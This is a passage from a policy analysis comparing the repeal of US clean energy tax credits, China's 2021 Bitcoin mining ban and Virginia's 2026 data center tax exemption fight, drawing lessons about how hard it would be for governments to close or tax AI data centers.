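| Clean energy manufacturing | Shortened it for wind parts and critical minerals, and added coal for steelmaking | $49 billion |
| Clean hydrogen | Plants must begin construction before 2028, not 2033 | $6 billion |
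| Renewable plants begun before 2025 | No significant change | None |
| Existing nuclear plants | Kept it, with limits on foreign ties | None |
| Carbon capture | Raised it for carbon that companies reuse | Costs $11 billion more |
| Clean fuels, including biofuels | Extended it from 2027 to 2029 but cut the aviation rate | Costs $26 billion more |

Party preference best explains this pattern. Trump had campaigned against wind power and electric cars, and Congress cut the credits for those most. Nuclear power, biofuels and carbon capture had more Republican support. Producers of coal for steelmaking gained a credit, even though that coal is not clean energy by any usual definition.

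The electric vehicle credits were widely distributed, but this did not visibly protect them. About 488,000 people claimed the credit for new cars in 2023, and Congress set it to end less than three months after Trump signed the bill. Car buyers are a large, unorganized group of the kind Olson described, and people who have already claimed the credit lose nothing when it ends.

Local investment may have helped protect the manufacturing credit, which supports factories directly. The law cut that credit's expected cost by only about half. House leaders also won over some of the March signers by keeping the biofuel credits. But biofuels had local producers, an organized industry and many Republican supporters, so it is unclear which of these did most to save the credits.

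Congress most clearly protected projects already under way. It did not change the older credits for renewable plants that had begun construction before 2025, although a 2023 estimate suggested that repealing the act's additions to those credits would save about $106 billion over eight years. Owners of these plants had already committed money on the promise of a credit. This fits the policy feedback prediction that existing investments are harder to attack than planned ones. By analogy, a government might end a tax break for future data centers fairly easily but still struggle to close a data center that is already running.

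### Party loyalty and the single bill

Local interests have changed some votes on clean energy. In 2023 the House voted on whether to overturn Biden's pause on new tariffs for solar panels that might have come from Chinese firms. American panel makers stood to gain from the tariffs, while developers that installed imported panels stood to lose. Nathan Mariano's analysis for CSIS found that each solar factory in a district more than doubled the likelihood that its representative would support the tariffs, which helps explain why 12 of the 206 Democrats who voted went against their party. Eight Republicans also voted against their party, but the number of solar developers in a district had no significant effect.

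Twelve votes are weak evidence for a general rule, but Mariano's comparison with 2025 is useful. The tariff vote concerned a single issue, and the solar industry was itself divided, so a Republican could defend a local firm without appearing to side with clean energy against the party. In 2025 Trump called the credits a "SCAM" and made their repeal a test of loyalty. Many Republicans also had more to fear from a primary challenger than from a Democrat. Of the 38 who demanded full repeal, 28 came from districts at least ten points more Republican than the country. This explains less well why Don Bacon of Nebraska signed the letters and still voted yes, since his district had narrowly favored the Democrats in the presidential election.

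Because the bill also contained tax cuts, immigration measures and changes to Medicaid, a member who wanted to save a battery factory's credit had to vote against the president's whole agenda. Carter had seven projects and 4,462 associated jobs in his district, and he defended his vote for the bill by pointing to tax cuts and border security. Unlike a base-closure list, the bill needed a majority to take effect, so a handful of Republicans could have blocked it until they got better terms.

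If bundling were the main obstacle, the credits' supporters should have done better on separate votes. The Office of Sen. Shaheen records one such vote in the Senate, on an amendment to keep current law for one of the expiring energy provisions. It failed 49 to 51. Democrats and their allies had 47 seats, so at least two Republicans supported it. That is a little more dissent than in the House, but still not enough to pass the amendment.

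The 2025 law also funded the Space Launch System, a rocket the White House wanted to retire, so party loyalty did not override every local interest. Representative Brian Babin defended the rocket but did not sign the March letter supporting the credits, although his Texas district had $5 billion of clean energy investment. Trump had never made the rocket a symbol of the Democratic Party. If that is why the rocket fared better than the credits, spreading data centers across the country would protect them best while neither party treats AI as the other's cause.

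### Unopened plants and voters who gave no credit

Many of the factories had few workers in 2025. Honda and LG planned 2,200 jobs at a battery plant near Jeffersonville, Ohio, but had hired only about 450 people when Congress was debating the bill. Inside Climate News argued that most of the employees and relatives who would have called their representatives did not yet have a reason to. Even fully staffed, the plants would have employed a small share of a congressional district's residents. Carter's 4,462 jobs were in a district of roughly 760,000 people. Thorpe's finding about military contracts suggests that districts may have depended on the plants too little to change their members' votes.

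More time might not have saved the credits. *Why Biden-era clean energy investment policies had limited political returns* (Gazmararian, Jensen and Tingley, 2026) surveyed about 5,000 Americans in 2024 and measured how far each lived from new clean energy projects. The fifth who lived nearest were about six percentage points more likely to have noticed a project than the fifth who lived farthest away in the same state. But they were no more likely to hold the Biden administration responsible for it, even when the factory was already operating. The survey cannot rule out a small effect, or a larger one among people who got jobs.

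People may have credited governors because governors talked about the projects more. The same researchers collected public statements on 327 manufacturing projects and found that governors commented more often than the White House did. Republican governors commented on 59 percent of the projects in their states and never credited Biden. Companies also tended to thank state and local officials.

Clean energy factories brought Democrats little electoral reward either. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Breaking Down or Charging Up* compared counties that received these factories with similar counties that did not, and found no gain for the Democratic candidate in the 2024 presidential election. Pike's *Deindustrialization, Decarbonization and Climate Investment* (2025) also found no general effect. It did find a shift of two to three points toward the Democrats in counties with both heavy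 import competition and high industrial emissions, perhaps because a new factory matters more to voters who have seen others close.

Opinions about the policy itself seem to have moved further. Balkir (2026), in *Green Subsidies and Local Transitions*, compared areas that got the act's bonus for fossil fuel communities with areas that had similar fossil fuel employment but unemployment too low to qualify. Support for requiring states to use a minimum amount of renewable energy rose by five percentage points more in the bonus areas. Among Republicans it rose by about ten points, from 50 percent. Construction wages rose by 7 percent relative to the comparison areas, which may partly explain the change in opinion. The comparison's main weakness is that opinion in places with higher unemployment could have changed for other reasons.

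These results are compatible, because a resident can like a new wind farm without knowing that a federal tax credit helped pay for it. Balkir's respondents were also asked about state requirements, and supporting those is very different from punishing a representative who votes to end a federal credit. None of the studies measured whether voters blame representatives for such votes, which probably matters more to a Republican member of Congress than whether voters thank Biden.

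Interviews by Kleinman Center researchers Parrish Bergquist and Michael Shepherd suggest why host communities did so little to resist the repeal. The two visited one county in Michigan and one in Kentucky, each with a Ford battery plant. Union leaders in the building trades understood that federal incentives mattered. Most other interviewees credited the states, which had spent decades trying to attract a manufacturer to the sites, and thought Ford had invested too much to withdraw. They therefore saw little need to defend the tax credits. Opponents of the Michigan plant were better organized, and in August 2024 they unseated three township board members who had supported it. In December 2025 Ford announced that it would move both plants away from electric vehicle work and lay off many of the workers in Kentucky.

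## China's 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining

In 2021 China's central government banned Bitcoin mining, an industry that local governments had tried to attract for years. It did not need a legislative vote to do so. Bitcoin miners ran warehouses full of specialized computers in many provinces, so the industry resembles AI infrastructure more closely than missile silos or battery factories do.

Bitcoin mining computers compete to solve mathematical puzzles, and the winner adds a batch of transactions to the currency's shared record and earns new bitcoins. The machines use a lot of electricity, so Chinese provinces with more power than they could use or send elsewhere hosted them in return for tax revenue and higher economic output.

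### What local governments gained

Local governments often sold miners power very cheaply or gave it away, according to Time's *Why China Is Cracking Down on Bitcoin Mining*. *CryptoMining*, a preliminary study by Benetton, Compiani and Morse (2019), found that mining substantially raised Chinese cities' business tax revenue relative to the size of their economies. Mining created few jobs. At one mine in Sichuan province, 80 employees looked after 80,000 machines, according to Caixin's *The Fall of China's Last Bitcoin Mining Haven* (2021).

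Other local businesses may have lost out. Chinese provinces fix electricity prices, so when a mine uses up the spare power, other users face rationing rather than higher bills. *When cryptomining comes to town* (Benetton, Compiani and Morse, 2023) found that in 52 inland city areas with mines, investment fell by 19 percent a year and wages by 10 percent after mining arrived, compared with similar areas. Those effects are very large, and some of the fall may have had other causes, since the 2019 version noted that places with declining industry tried hardest to attract miners. Still, the mines probably had more supporters in city governments than among residents.

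### From a regional quota to a national ban

The closures began in Inner Mongolia, a coal-rich region with about 8 percent of the world's Bitcoin mining. Fortune (2021) reported that it was the only region to exceed the energy quotas that the central government had set for several regions in 2019, and that its leaders received a reprimand. They blamed the mines, and in August 2020 they took cheap electricity rates away from 21 of the region's 30 mines. In March 2021 they ordered every mine to close.

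On May 21, 2021, a central government committee under Vice Premier Liu He announced a crackdown on Bitcoin mining and trading. The committee's stated reason was economic stability, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing, 27 May 2021* (2021). In a second Fortune report (2021), an unnamed participant in high-level meetings said another reason was that demand from Bitcoin mines had led some coal producers to reopen idle pits without permission, and that fatal accidents had increased.

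The table lists the main orders. The dates come partly from China Daily's *Inner Mongolia shutters cryptocurrency mining operations* (2021), the news site Forkast, and Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021).

| Date in 2021 | Authority | Order |
|---|---|---|
| March 9 | Inner Mongolia | Close all mines by the end of April |
| May 21 | Central government committee | Crack down on mining and trading |
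| May 25 | Inner Mongolia | Draft penalties for miners and for anyone who helps them |
| Early June | Qinghai, and Changji prefecture in Xinjiang | Stop mining |
| June 18 | Sichuan | Close 26 suspected mines by June 20 and search for others |
| September 24 | Eleven central agencies | Ban new mines and phase out existing ones nationwide |

Some provinces went further than others. In June, several news sites reported that Yunnan, which had about 5 percent of world mining, had banned mining, then withdrew the story because the notice seemed to be fake. Barrett (2021), in *Another Chinese province bans Bitcoin mining*, explained that Yunnan's energy bureau was pursuing miners who used power without authorization, and that the province had not banned mining directly.

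The September notice banned new mines immediately but allowed existing ones an "orderly" exit. This fits the policy feedback prediction that existing sites are harder to close than planned ones, although the provinces had shut many of the largest mines by then.

### Power cuts, prices and inspections

Electricity suppliers did much of the enforcement. Ye and Feng's *China's cryptocurrency crackdown intensifies* reports that Sichuan's state grid company had identified the 26 suspected mines. The province told power companies to fully cut off any other miners they found, according to CoinDesk's *Sichuan becomes latest Chinese province to order bitcoin miner shutdown*. Officials then tracked electricity use and reported on it daily. The mine with 80,000 machines shut down at 9 p.m. on June 19, and two days later villagers were loading the machines onto a truck.

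The central agencies also added 0.30 yuan per kilowatt-hour to the electricity price for mines that were still winding down, and let provinces add more. Inner Mongolia added 1 yuan and Sichuan 2 yuan. Businesses there normally paid about 0.6 to 0.8 yuan, so a mine paying the higher price would probably lose money even if nobody disconnected it.

Inspectors had to find mines disguised as other facilities. Inner Mongolia opened a hotline for public tips, and one of its cities asked residents to look out for mines disguised as data centers. In 2022 the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization told every data center operator in the city to check its own sites and sign a pledge not to mine. Operators who broke the pledge faced higher electricity prices and a mark on their public credit record.

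Courts made mining riskier by refusing to enforce contracts for it. A Beijing court rejected a claim for 5.3 million yuan in mining income lost to power cuts, ruling that the agreement was void because mining wasted energy and violated public order. The Supreme People's Court later published the ruling as a model.

### The official in Jiangxi

The central government also put pressure on officials. Inner Mongolia's draft penalties included referring officials to anti-corruption investigators if they helped miners, according to Caixin's *Walls Close In on Cryptocurrency Miners in Inner Mongolia* (2021). From September, assessments of local governments' energy performance took the ban on new mines into account.

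The best-known case involves Xiao Yi, Communist Party secretary of Fuzhou, a city in Jiangxi province, until May 2021. In about 2017 he went to Germany with a local businessman, Lin Qingxing, to sign a deal with Genesis Mining for a "supercomputing" center. The Block's *The story behind a massive bitcoin mining heist in China* (2021) reports that the planned investment exceeded $1.6 billion and that the city promised land, resources and political support. The partners later fell out, and Genesis sued to recover its machines. People familiar with the lawsuit told The Block that the local government had protected Lin.

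The mine used a tenth of the city's electricity while posing as a big data company. State television said Xiao told the company to "put up a performance" when other officials came to inspect it (Shen, 2023, *Crypto-mining Chinese official given life in prison for scheme involving bribes*).

The Party expelled Xiao in November 2021. He was the first official expelled over alleged corruption linked to mining, according to Wang's *China accuses digital economy promoter of crypto-linked corruption*. In August 2023 a court sentenced him to life in prison for bribery and abuse of power, according to Caixin's *Ex-Provincial Official Gets Life for Bribery and Aiding Crypto Mining* (2023). The abuse of power consisted of giving miners financial and electricity support from 2017 to 2021. The bribes, which the court treated separately, totaled more than 125 million yuan ($17 million) and dated back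 to 2008.

Bribes that large could have brought a very long prison sentence on their own, so the case does not show what an honest official would have risked by sheltering a mine. It also came too late to explain why local officials closed mines in June 2021, though it may have encouraged compliance afterwards. Three days after the expulsion, the national planning agency announced another campaign, partly against mines backed by state-owned companies, according to TechNode's *Corrupt Chinese official case offers clues on the country's crypto mining ban* (2021).

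### Local resistance without elections

The best evidence of local reluctance comes from Sichuan. In 2019 its government set up zones for industries that could use surplus rainy-season hydropower. Feng and Borak reported in *Bitcoin dreams dry up in China* that officials had once praised nine of the 26 suspected mines as model enterprises.

Four days after the central announcement, Sichuan's energy regulator called a June 2 meeting with power companies to ask how much hydropower the province would waste if the mines closed, according to Sixth Tone's *After Inner Mongolia Bitcoin Ban, Sichuan Mulls Mining Shutdown* (2021). The meeting ended without a decision. Miners reportedly had until September to leave, which would have let them use the summer's cheap power. South China Morning Post's *Sichuan takes lenient stance on bitcoin mining amid national crackdown* described the province as "dragging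 its feet". On June 18, the province gave the 26 companies two days to shut down.

Sichuan's reluctance therefore delayed the closures by about four weeks. The province may have had less reason to protect miners than in earlier years, because the rains were late and other customers wanted more electricity. It had already cut off miners temporarily in May to ration power, and Fortune (2021) listed it among several provinces with power shortages in June.

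The approval rule also left Sichuan's officials with little room to resist. The Party, rather than local voters, chooses China's provincial leaders, and the June order included a reminder to local governments to be aware of their "political stance". Local interests were in much the same position as American base towns in the 1960s, when the defense secretary could close a base without a vote in Congress, and both lost.

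The energy quotas also gave some local officials their own reason to close mines. Inner Mongolia shut 35 mining companies between January and April 2021, which could save 5.2 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Closing factories to save as much energy would probably have put far more people out of work.

Local governments in China evidently had a financial interest in computing sites, and they acted on it even though none of them faced an election over the mines. They delayed, and in Fuzhou they also disguised the mining and protected it in a lawsuit. Outsiders probably saw only part of this resistance, since officials who shelter a banned business have good reason to hide it.

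China held no vote on the ban, so the case cannot show whether spreading sites across districts would produce a blocking majority in a democracy. It also does not show that a democracy would have found it hard to close the mines. In upstate New York, where electricity prices rise with demand, Benetton and colleagues estimated that mining cost households $204 million a year and small businesses $92 million. Extra local tax revenue offset only about 14 percent of this. Many voters there might have welcomed the mines' closure.

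### How much mining stopped

The usual estimates of each country's share of worldwide Bitcoin mining come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research center at the University of Cambridge. Most miners join "pools", which combine their computing power and share the rewards. The Centre bases its estimates on aggregated data from several large pools about where their members' internet addresses appear to be.

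This method put China's share of world mining at 65 percent in April 2020, as Sixth Tone reported, and 46 percent in April 2021. The share was already falling before the central order, partly because mining was growing faster in the United States. The estimate was zero for July and August 2021, 22 percent for September, and 21 percent for January 2022.

In *Bitcoin mining* (2022), the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance doubts its own estimate that mining in China fell to zero. Miners could hardly have found or built hidden sites for about a fifth of the world's mining in a single month. Many probably kept going or soon restarted, using virtual private networks (VPNs) to make their machines appear to be abroad. After the initial alarm, they seem to have switched back to Chinese connections, which are faster and so slightly more profitable. The Centre's data also show suspiciously high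 shares for Germany and Ireland, where it knows of no significant mining.

*Explaining Sustained Blockchain Decentralization with Quasi-Experiments* (2025) treats China's reported share of zero as closer to the truth. It argues that worldwide mining power fell by about 51 percent, close to the 44 percent share that China had before the ban. This is good evidence that the mines did shut down, because analysts can estimate the worldwide total without knowing where any machine is, so miners could not have caused the drop by using VPNs to disguise their locations.

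The two accounts are consistent if most Chinese machines were off in late June and some came back under foreign addresses in July and August. The worldwide total reached its low on June 27. Cambridge's figures imply that by August it averaged about twice that level, so the increase could have included both hidden Chinese mining and machines that had moved abroad.

By the end of 2021, worldwide mining had almost returned to its level before the ban. China's 21 percent share in January 2022 therefore suggests that it had a little under half as much mining as in April 2021. The government had closed the large, visible mines within weeks, but it had not ended mining in the country.

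Much of the rest moved abroad. Bitcoin pays out roughly the same total reward however many machines compete for it, so when Chinese mines closed, miners elsewhere earned more and had a reason to expand, as *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) explains. The American share of Bitcoin mining rose from 22 percent in June 2021 to 35 percent in August. The move still served China's aims of saving energy and limiting financial risk at home, but a government that closed a data center over a dangerous AI model would gain little if the model moved elsewhere.

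### The later rebound

Some miners who stayed in China scattered their machines. In Forkast's *Beijing banned crypto mining, so China miners went underground*, one said he had more than 20 machines in five rural locations, with only a few in each house so that their electricity use wouldn't stand out. He said local governments had earned money from mining before the ban, and that miners with better connections to officials could stay. In March 2022 the Party's anti-corruption agency warned that some public servants were using state resources to mine.

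Reuters' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* reported in November 2025 that China was again the third-largest mining country. Hashrate Index, which tracks the industry, put China's share at 14 percent at the end of October, and the data firm CryptoQuant estimated 15 to 20 percent. The government had not officially relaxed the ban. The Cambridge figures suggest that a good deal of mining had continued throughout, although Reuters described a recovery from zero. A 14 percent share does not necessarily mean that China was mining less than in 2022, because the worldwide total has grown.

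Bitcoin's price reached a record that October, which made mining more profitable. A miner in Xinjiang told Reuters that the region had a lot of energy it could not send elsewhere. A source at a maker of mining machines said another reason was that some cash-strapped local governments had overinvested in data centers, which created a surplus of electricity and computing power. If so, this overinvestment had given those governments a new reason to tolerate miners. However, this explanation comes from one unnamed industry source, and Reuters did not identify any government that had knowingly let miners in.

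Sales figures provide some evidence of the rebound. Canaan, a large manufacturer of mining machines, earned 30.3 percent of its revenue in China in 2024, up from 2.8 percent in 2022. But some buyers in China may run their machines abroad. The head of a Chinese repair company told Forkast in 2022 that about 80 percent of his clients were from China, but that most wanted to move their equipment overseas.

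### Mining machines and AI data centers

The hardware differs in ways that affect both how easily a government can close a site and how hard its owner will fight.

| | Bitcoin mine | Large AI data center |
|---|---|---|
| Size | A few machines in a house, or tens of thousands in a warehouse | Often tens of thousands of chips or more, on one campus |
| Mobility | Machines can run almost anywhere with power and basic cooling | Chips are portable, but need another building with heavy electrical and cooling equipment |
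| Visibility | Small mines are easy to hide | The building is hard to hide, but the work inside it is not |
| Power draw | From a few kilowatts to over 100 megawatts | From tens of megawatts to a gigawatt or more |
| Networks | An ordinary internet connection is enough | Training needs very fast links between chips, and serving users needs good outside connections |

Miners probably resisted the ban less because they could move their machines. A new mining machine cost $10,000 to $13,000 and lasted about three years, according to BuzzFeed News' *For Small Towns Betting On Bitcoin, Mining Companies Are A Flight Risk*, so an owner who expected a ban could save most of his investment by moving the machines elsewhere. The owner of the 80,000-machine site in Sichuan sent employees to look for sites in North America and Kazakhstan soon after the May announcement, and by mid-June his company had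 bought an oilfield in Canada. An AI company would lose more by leaving because it cannot move its building or grid connection. It therefore has a stronger reason to stay and oppose a closure.

On the other hand, a government could more easily enforce the closure of a large AI data center. Scattering its chips among farmhouses would make training a leading model impractical, because the chips have to exchange huge amounts of data. Running a finished model takes fewer chips, so an operator could more plausibly continue that work at small sites after losing a large one.

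A ban on particular AI work would be harder to enforce than an order to close a building. Fuzhou's mine passed for a big data company for several years despite its heavy use of power. An AI data center running a forbidden model could look the same from outside and use the same amount of electricity as one running a permitted model.

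## Virginia's dispute over its data center tax exemption

Virginia has about 35 percent of the country's data centers, more than any other state, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Virginia Lawmakers Strike Data Center Tax Deal After Budget Standoff* (2026). Data center operators there generally pay no sales tax on the computers inside. In 2026 the state Senate tried to end this exemption. Ending it would have cost the companies money without closing any data centers. The House of Delegates and the governor refused, and the three sides settled on a temporary tax on data centers' electricity.

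A state that cannot withdraw a subsidy will probably struggle to close a data center. Party conflict decided what happened to the federal clean energy credits, but it cannot explain this result, because Democrats controlled both chambers of Virginia's legislature and the governorship.

### Terms of the exemption

Virginia's sales tax is 5.3 to 7 percent, depending on the locality. Qualifying data center operators and their tenants do not pay it on servers, software, cooling equipment or backup generators. To qualify, an operator must generally invest at least $150 million, create at least 50 jobs paying 1.5 times the prevailing average wage, and sign an agreement with the state's economic development agency (Wingfield, 2026, *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax*). In economically distressed areas, $70 million and 10 jobs are enough. The exemption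 also covers replacement equipment, so a company avoids the tax again each time it replaces its servers, typically about every five years.

The exemption dates from 2010, though some companies had a similar tax break from 2008. It expires in June 2035 for most operators. In 2023 the legislature offered later expiration dates to the largest investors, to carry out a deal Governor Glenn Youngkin had made with Amazon's cloud computing business. A company that invests at least $35 billion and creates 1,000 jobs can keep the exemption until 2040, and one that invests $100 billion and creates 2,500 jobs can keep it until 2050. The Senate passed the final version 36 to 4, with votes from several of the senators who later tried to end the exemption.

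### What it costs

The exemption has cost Virginia far more than forecast. The Commonwealth Institute's *Virginia’s Data Center Tax Debate* (2026) reports that legislators first expected to give up about $2.1 million a year. When they renewed the exemption in 2016, the forecast for fiscal 2021 was $56.6 million. For years, the state did not know the actual cost because it collected little data from the companies. Once reporting improved, Virginia's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), which evaluates state programs for the legislature, raised its estimates from $80–100 million a year to $412–685 million, according to its *Economic Development Incentives 2024*.

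The Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026) has the most complete figures. Companies reported saving $1.29 billion in fiscal 2024 and $1.94 billion in fiscal 2025, about 900 times the first forecast. The state did not independently check these figures.

Some accounts put the 2025 cost at $1.6 billion, most likely because the $1.94 billion figure includes sales tax that would have gone to local governments. Localities normally receive one percentage point of the tax, which is about $0.33 billion on the $33.2 billion in exempt purchases. Subtracting that leaves about $1.6 billion, which Loudoun Democrats' *Statement of Support for Eliminating Tax Exemptions for Data Center Equipment* describes as revenue forgone by the state. This explanation does not fully fit the reported growth rates, since Uptime Institute (2026) describes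 the $1.6 billion as a 118 percent increase in one year, while the companies' reported savings rose by 50 percent.

Both numbers also had other meanings in the budget dispute. The Senate expected its repeal to raise $1.9 billion over two years, and the chairs of the two budget committees later agreed to seek $1.6 billion from data centers over the same two years.

Fifty-six companies claimed the exemption in fiscal 2025, but most of the savings go to a few; JLARC found that five companies received 82 percent of the benefit in 2023. Participating data centers directly employed 9,395 people in 2025, so the state and its localities gave up about $207,000 per job that year. The cost falls to about $62,000 per job when including the 22,107 jobs that the state's economic development agency attributes to data centers elsewhere in the economy.

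### Why counties gain and the state loses

The state gives up most of the sales tax, but counties collect most of the taxes that data centers do pay. Counties tax the land and buildings, and every year they tax the computers on their depreciated value. A new server that is exempt from the state sales tax therefore still adds to a county's revenue.

The Department of Taxation's report projects that investments made in fiscal 2024 and 2025 will generate $5.3 billion in other taxes over five years, compared with $3.2 billion in forgone sales tax. But localities get $3.6 billion of the new revenue and gave up only about $0.5 billion in sales tax, while the state gets $1.7 billion and gave up roughly $2.7 billion. The projection may be generous because it comes from the agency that recruits companies to Virginia, and because the agency's model counts existing jobs as jobs that the exemption saved.

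JLARC's own estimates are worse for the state. In 2024, it found that each dollar of forgone tax brought in about 48 cents of state revenue. In November 2026, it put the return at 22 cents, according to Potomac Local News' *Virginia data center tax break returns 22 cents per $1* (2026). From fiscal 2021 to 2025, the exemption saved data centers an average of $811.5 million a year in state taxes, while the activity it attracted generated $179.4 million a year. The return may be low partly because the state earns most of its revenue from workers' incomes and spending, and data centers' equipment purchases have grown much faster than their hiring. Between 2024 and 2025, exempt purchases rose by 53 percent and jobs by 18 percent.

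Forgone tax is a loss to the state only if the company would have bought the equipment in Virginia anyway, so the 22-cent figure does not by itself show that the state would gain from repeal. In 2019 JLARC estimated that 90 percent of the investment would have gone elsewhere without the exemption. At that rate, the state would have collected about $81 million a year in sales tax without the exemption, less than the $179 million that the attracted activity generated. If a third of the investment would have come anyway, the state would have collected about $270 million, and the exemption would have lost the state money.

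The 90 percent estimate applies to companies choosing where to build. A company that already has a building and a grid connection in Virginia cannot move them, so it would probably keep replacing its servers there and pay the tax, at least for some years. The Senate also seems to assume that most purchases would continue, since it forecasts $1.9 billion from the first 18 months of repeal. Ending the exemption could therefore raise a lot of money at first, but Virginia could lose new projects later.

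### Loudoun and Prince William

Loudoun and Prince William, two counties west of Washington, have the most at stake. JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) found that data centers provided from less than 1 percent to 31 percent of local revenue in the five localities with relatively mature markets, with Loudoun at the top. Revenue from data centers has since grown quickly in both counties.

| | Loudoun | Prince William |
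|---|---|---|
| Revenue in the 2024 study | $733 million, or 31% of all revenue | $110 million, or 7% of all revenue |
| Newer figure | $1.2 billion expected in 2026 | $549.7 million projected for fiscal 2027 |
| Newer share | 45% of local taxes | 28% of general revenue |
| Tax on data center computers, per $100 of value | $4.15, unchanged | $4.50, up from $3.70 in 2024 |
| Tax on homes, per $100 of value | $0.805, down 48 cents in 13 years | $0.865, down from $0.906 |

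The newer shares exclude some revenue, such as state aid, so they are not directly comparable with those from 2024. The dollar amounts also grew. Prince William County's *2025 Data Center Industry Tax Revenue Report* (2026) shows that data center tax revenue rose from $293.7 million in tax year 2024 to $465.9 million in tax year 2025, as ten new buildings opened and the tax rate on computers increased.

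Homeowners have benefited from data center revenue. According to SWVA Today's *Data center industry reaches critical crossroads in Virginia*, Buddy Rizer, who has run economic development in Loudoun for almost 20 years, said the money had let the county build 32 schools and cut the tax rate on homes. A cut of 48 cents per $100 is worth $3,360 a year on a house assessed at $700,000. Rising house prices probably made some of that cut possible, because a county can collect the same revenue at a lower rate when values go up. In Prince William, the 2026 rate cut reduced the average residential tax bill by $56, according to the county's *Board of County Supervisors Adopts FY2027 Budget*. The county's schools receive 57 percent of its general revenue under a standing agreement, so they also have a direct interest in the data centers.

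Both counties have also found data center revenue hard to predict. Loudoun overestimated it one year, when power grid problems delayed equipment upgrades, then underestimated it the next, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Virginia's Loudoun County considers revenue stabilization fund*. In 2023 the county created a reserve to protect its budget from such swings. The proposed contribution to it for fiscal 2026 was $47.7 million (Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026*), about two weeks of the data center revenue the county now expects. Prince William warns of "greater complexity in forecasting" in its revenue report.

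*FY 2027 Budget* (2026), a presentation by the civic group Loudoun Coalition, calls on the county to "stop the rise in data center tax dependence". Data centers supplied 69 percent of that year's increase in local taxes. The group wants the county to slow its spending growth and use "excess" data center taxes to avoid new debt. It also says the county's supervisors recognize that construction will soon end. Rizer agrees that "we're about done", because the county is running out of suitable land.

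### The 2026 budget fight

Virginia passes a budget every two years, and in 2026 it had to replace federal funding it expected to lose for safety-net programs. The Senate's budget would have ended the exemption on January 1, 2027, more than eight years early. Louise Lucas, the Democrat who chairs the Senate's finance committee, led the effort.

The House budget kept the exemption until 2035 but added conditions. Data centers would have had to remove most fossil fuel generators from their sites by July 2027, meet clean energy targets ten years earlier than the state's largest utility, and install cleaner backup generators by 2031. The industry said many existing data centers could not comply, according to DLA Piper's *Virginia General Assembly proposes to eliminate sales and use tax exemption* (2026). If that was true, the House plan would also have ended the exemption for many companies,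 though the industry had an incentive to exaggerate.

The legislature missed its March budget deadline. That week, representatives of Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, met privately with budget negotiators, according to Inside Climate News' *Virginia Democrats Fail to Reach Compromise on Data Center Tax Exemption*. Governor Abigail Spanberger suggested taxing data centers' electricity instead of their equipment.

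A special session on April 23 lasted only a few hours. By then Lucas and Luke Torian, who chairs the House Appropriations Committee, had agreed on the $1.6 billion target but not on how to raise it. The industry made two offers, the later one worth $1.1 billion over two years if the state extended the exemption by five years. Lucas rejected both. In mid-June senators discussed a $1.7 billion "impact fee".

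On June 22, eight days before the old budget ran out, the Senate voted 23 to 16 and the House 71 to 22 for a compromise. It kept the exemption without the House's clean energy conditions and added a two-year tax on data centers of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. Don Scott, the House speaker, had called the dispute "a civil war among Democrats". In The Franklin News-Post (2026), he said the legislature had ended up where it would have been in March, but "with a lot of pain".

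### How the electricity tax works

The state expects the tax to raise $600 million a year. At $0.011 per kilowatt-hour, that is about 55 billion kilowatt-hours, or an average draw of 6.2 gigawatts. VACo's *Comprehensive JLARC Study on Data Centers Highlights Positive Impacts to Virginia Economy* put the industry's needs at 5 gigawatts in 2024. The forecast implies that data centers use about a quarter more power than they did then, which is plausible given how much the industry has built.

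The law also caps the tax at $600 million a year, and the state will refund anything above that to the operators. Once the industry reaches the cap, using more electricity doesn't increase its total tax. If data centers used 80 billion kilowatt-hours in a year, the effective rate would fall to 0.75 cents per kilowatt-hour.

State finance staff expect the exemption to cost $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027, $1.35 billion in 2028 and up to $1.79 billion by 2032 (Andrews, 2026, *Virginia budget with data center tax moves to Spanberger's desk*). These forecasts are lower than the 2025 figure of $1.94 billion, probably because they leave out local taxes. In its first two years, the electricity tax would recover a little under half of the exemption's cost. The tax expires in June 2028, seven years before the exemption.

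The dispute has continued since June. The budget requires a legislative subcommittee to study the exemption and, by December 15, 2026, recommend ways to raise more money from data centers. Danica Roem, a Democratic senator from Prince William, has proposed repeal for the past four years and plans to do so again in 2027. Glen Sturtevant, a Republican senator, asked Spanberger in July to stop all new data center development. She replied that localities should decide, according to The Daily Signal's *Data Center Tax Break Under Fire*.

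### Legislators and their districts

If local benefits determined legislators' positions, members from data center counties would have defended the exemption and other members would have opposed it. The June votes were on the whole budget, so they don't show each member's position on the exemption. The table instead shows what ten legislators said publicly or did in committee.

| Legislator | Area | Position |
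|---|---|---|
| Sen. Lucas (D) | Portsmouth | End the exemption |
| Sen. Roem (D) | Prince William | End it |
| Sen. Stuart (R) | King George | End it |
| Sen. Sturtevant (R) | South of Richmond | End it |
| Sen. Deeds (D) | Charlottesville | End it, or add clean energy conditions |
| Sen. Marsden (D) | Fairfax | Voted for the Senate budget but feared harm to the state's reputation |
| Sen. Peake (R) | Lynchburg | Keep it |
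| Del. Torian (D) | Prince William | Keep it |
| Speaker Scott (D) | Portsmouth | Keep it |
| Del. Sullivan (D) | Fairfax | Keep it, with clean energy conditions |

These legislators' positions followed their chamber more closely than their district. Lucas and Scott both represent Portsmouth but disagreed, as did Roem and Torian, who are both from Prince William. Reporters chose whom to quote, so these legislators may not be typical, but local interest alone doesn't easily explain the two disagreements. Torian's position does fit the older evidence about committee seats, since he was the House's chief budget writer and came from a county that gets more than a quarter of its general revenue from data centers.

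Opinion in Loudoun was also divided. Russet Perry, one of its Democratic senators, called Loudoun and Prince William "overly saturated" with data centers. Laura TeKrony, a county supervisor, wanted the state to phase out the exemption, and the county's Democratic committee supported ending it. Rizer, whose job is to attract business, wanted the state to keep its word. In a Gallup survey, seven in ten Americans opposed data centers in their communities, but the survey was national and included no questions about taxes, so it is weak evidence of how Virginians view the exemption.

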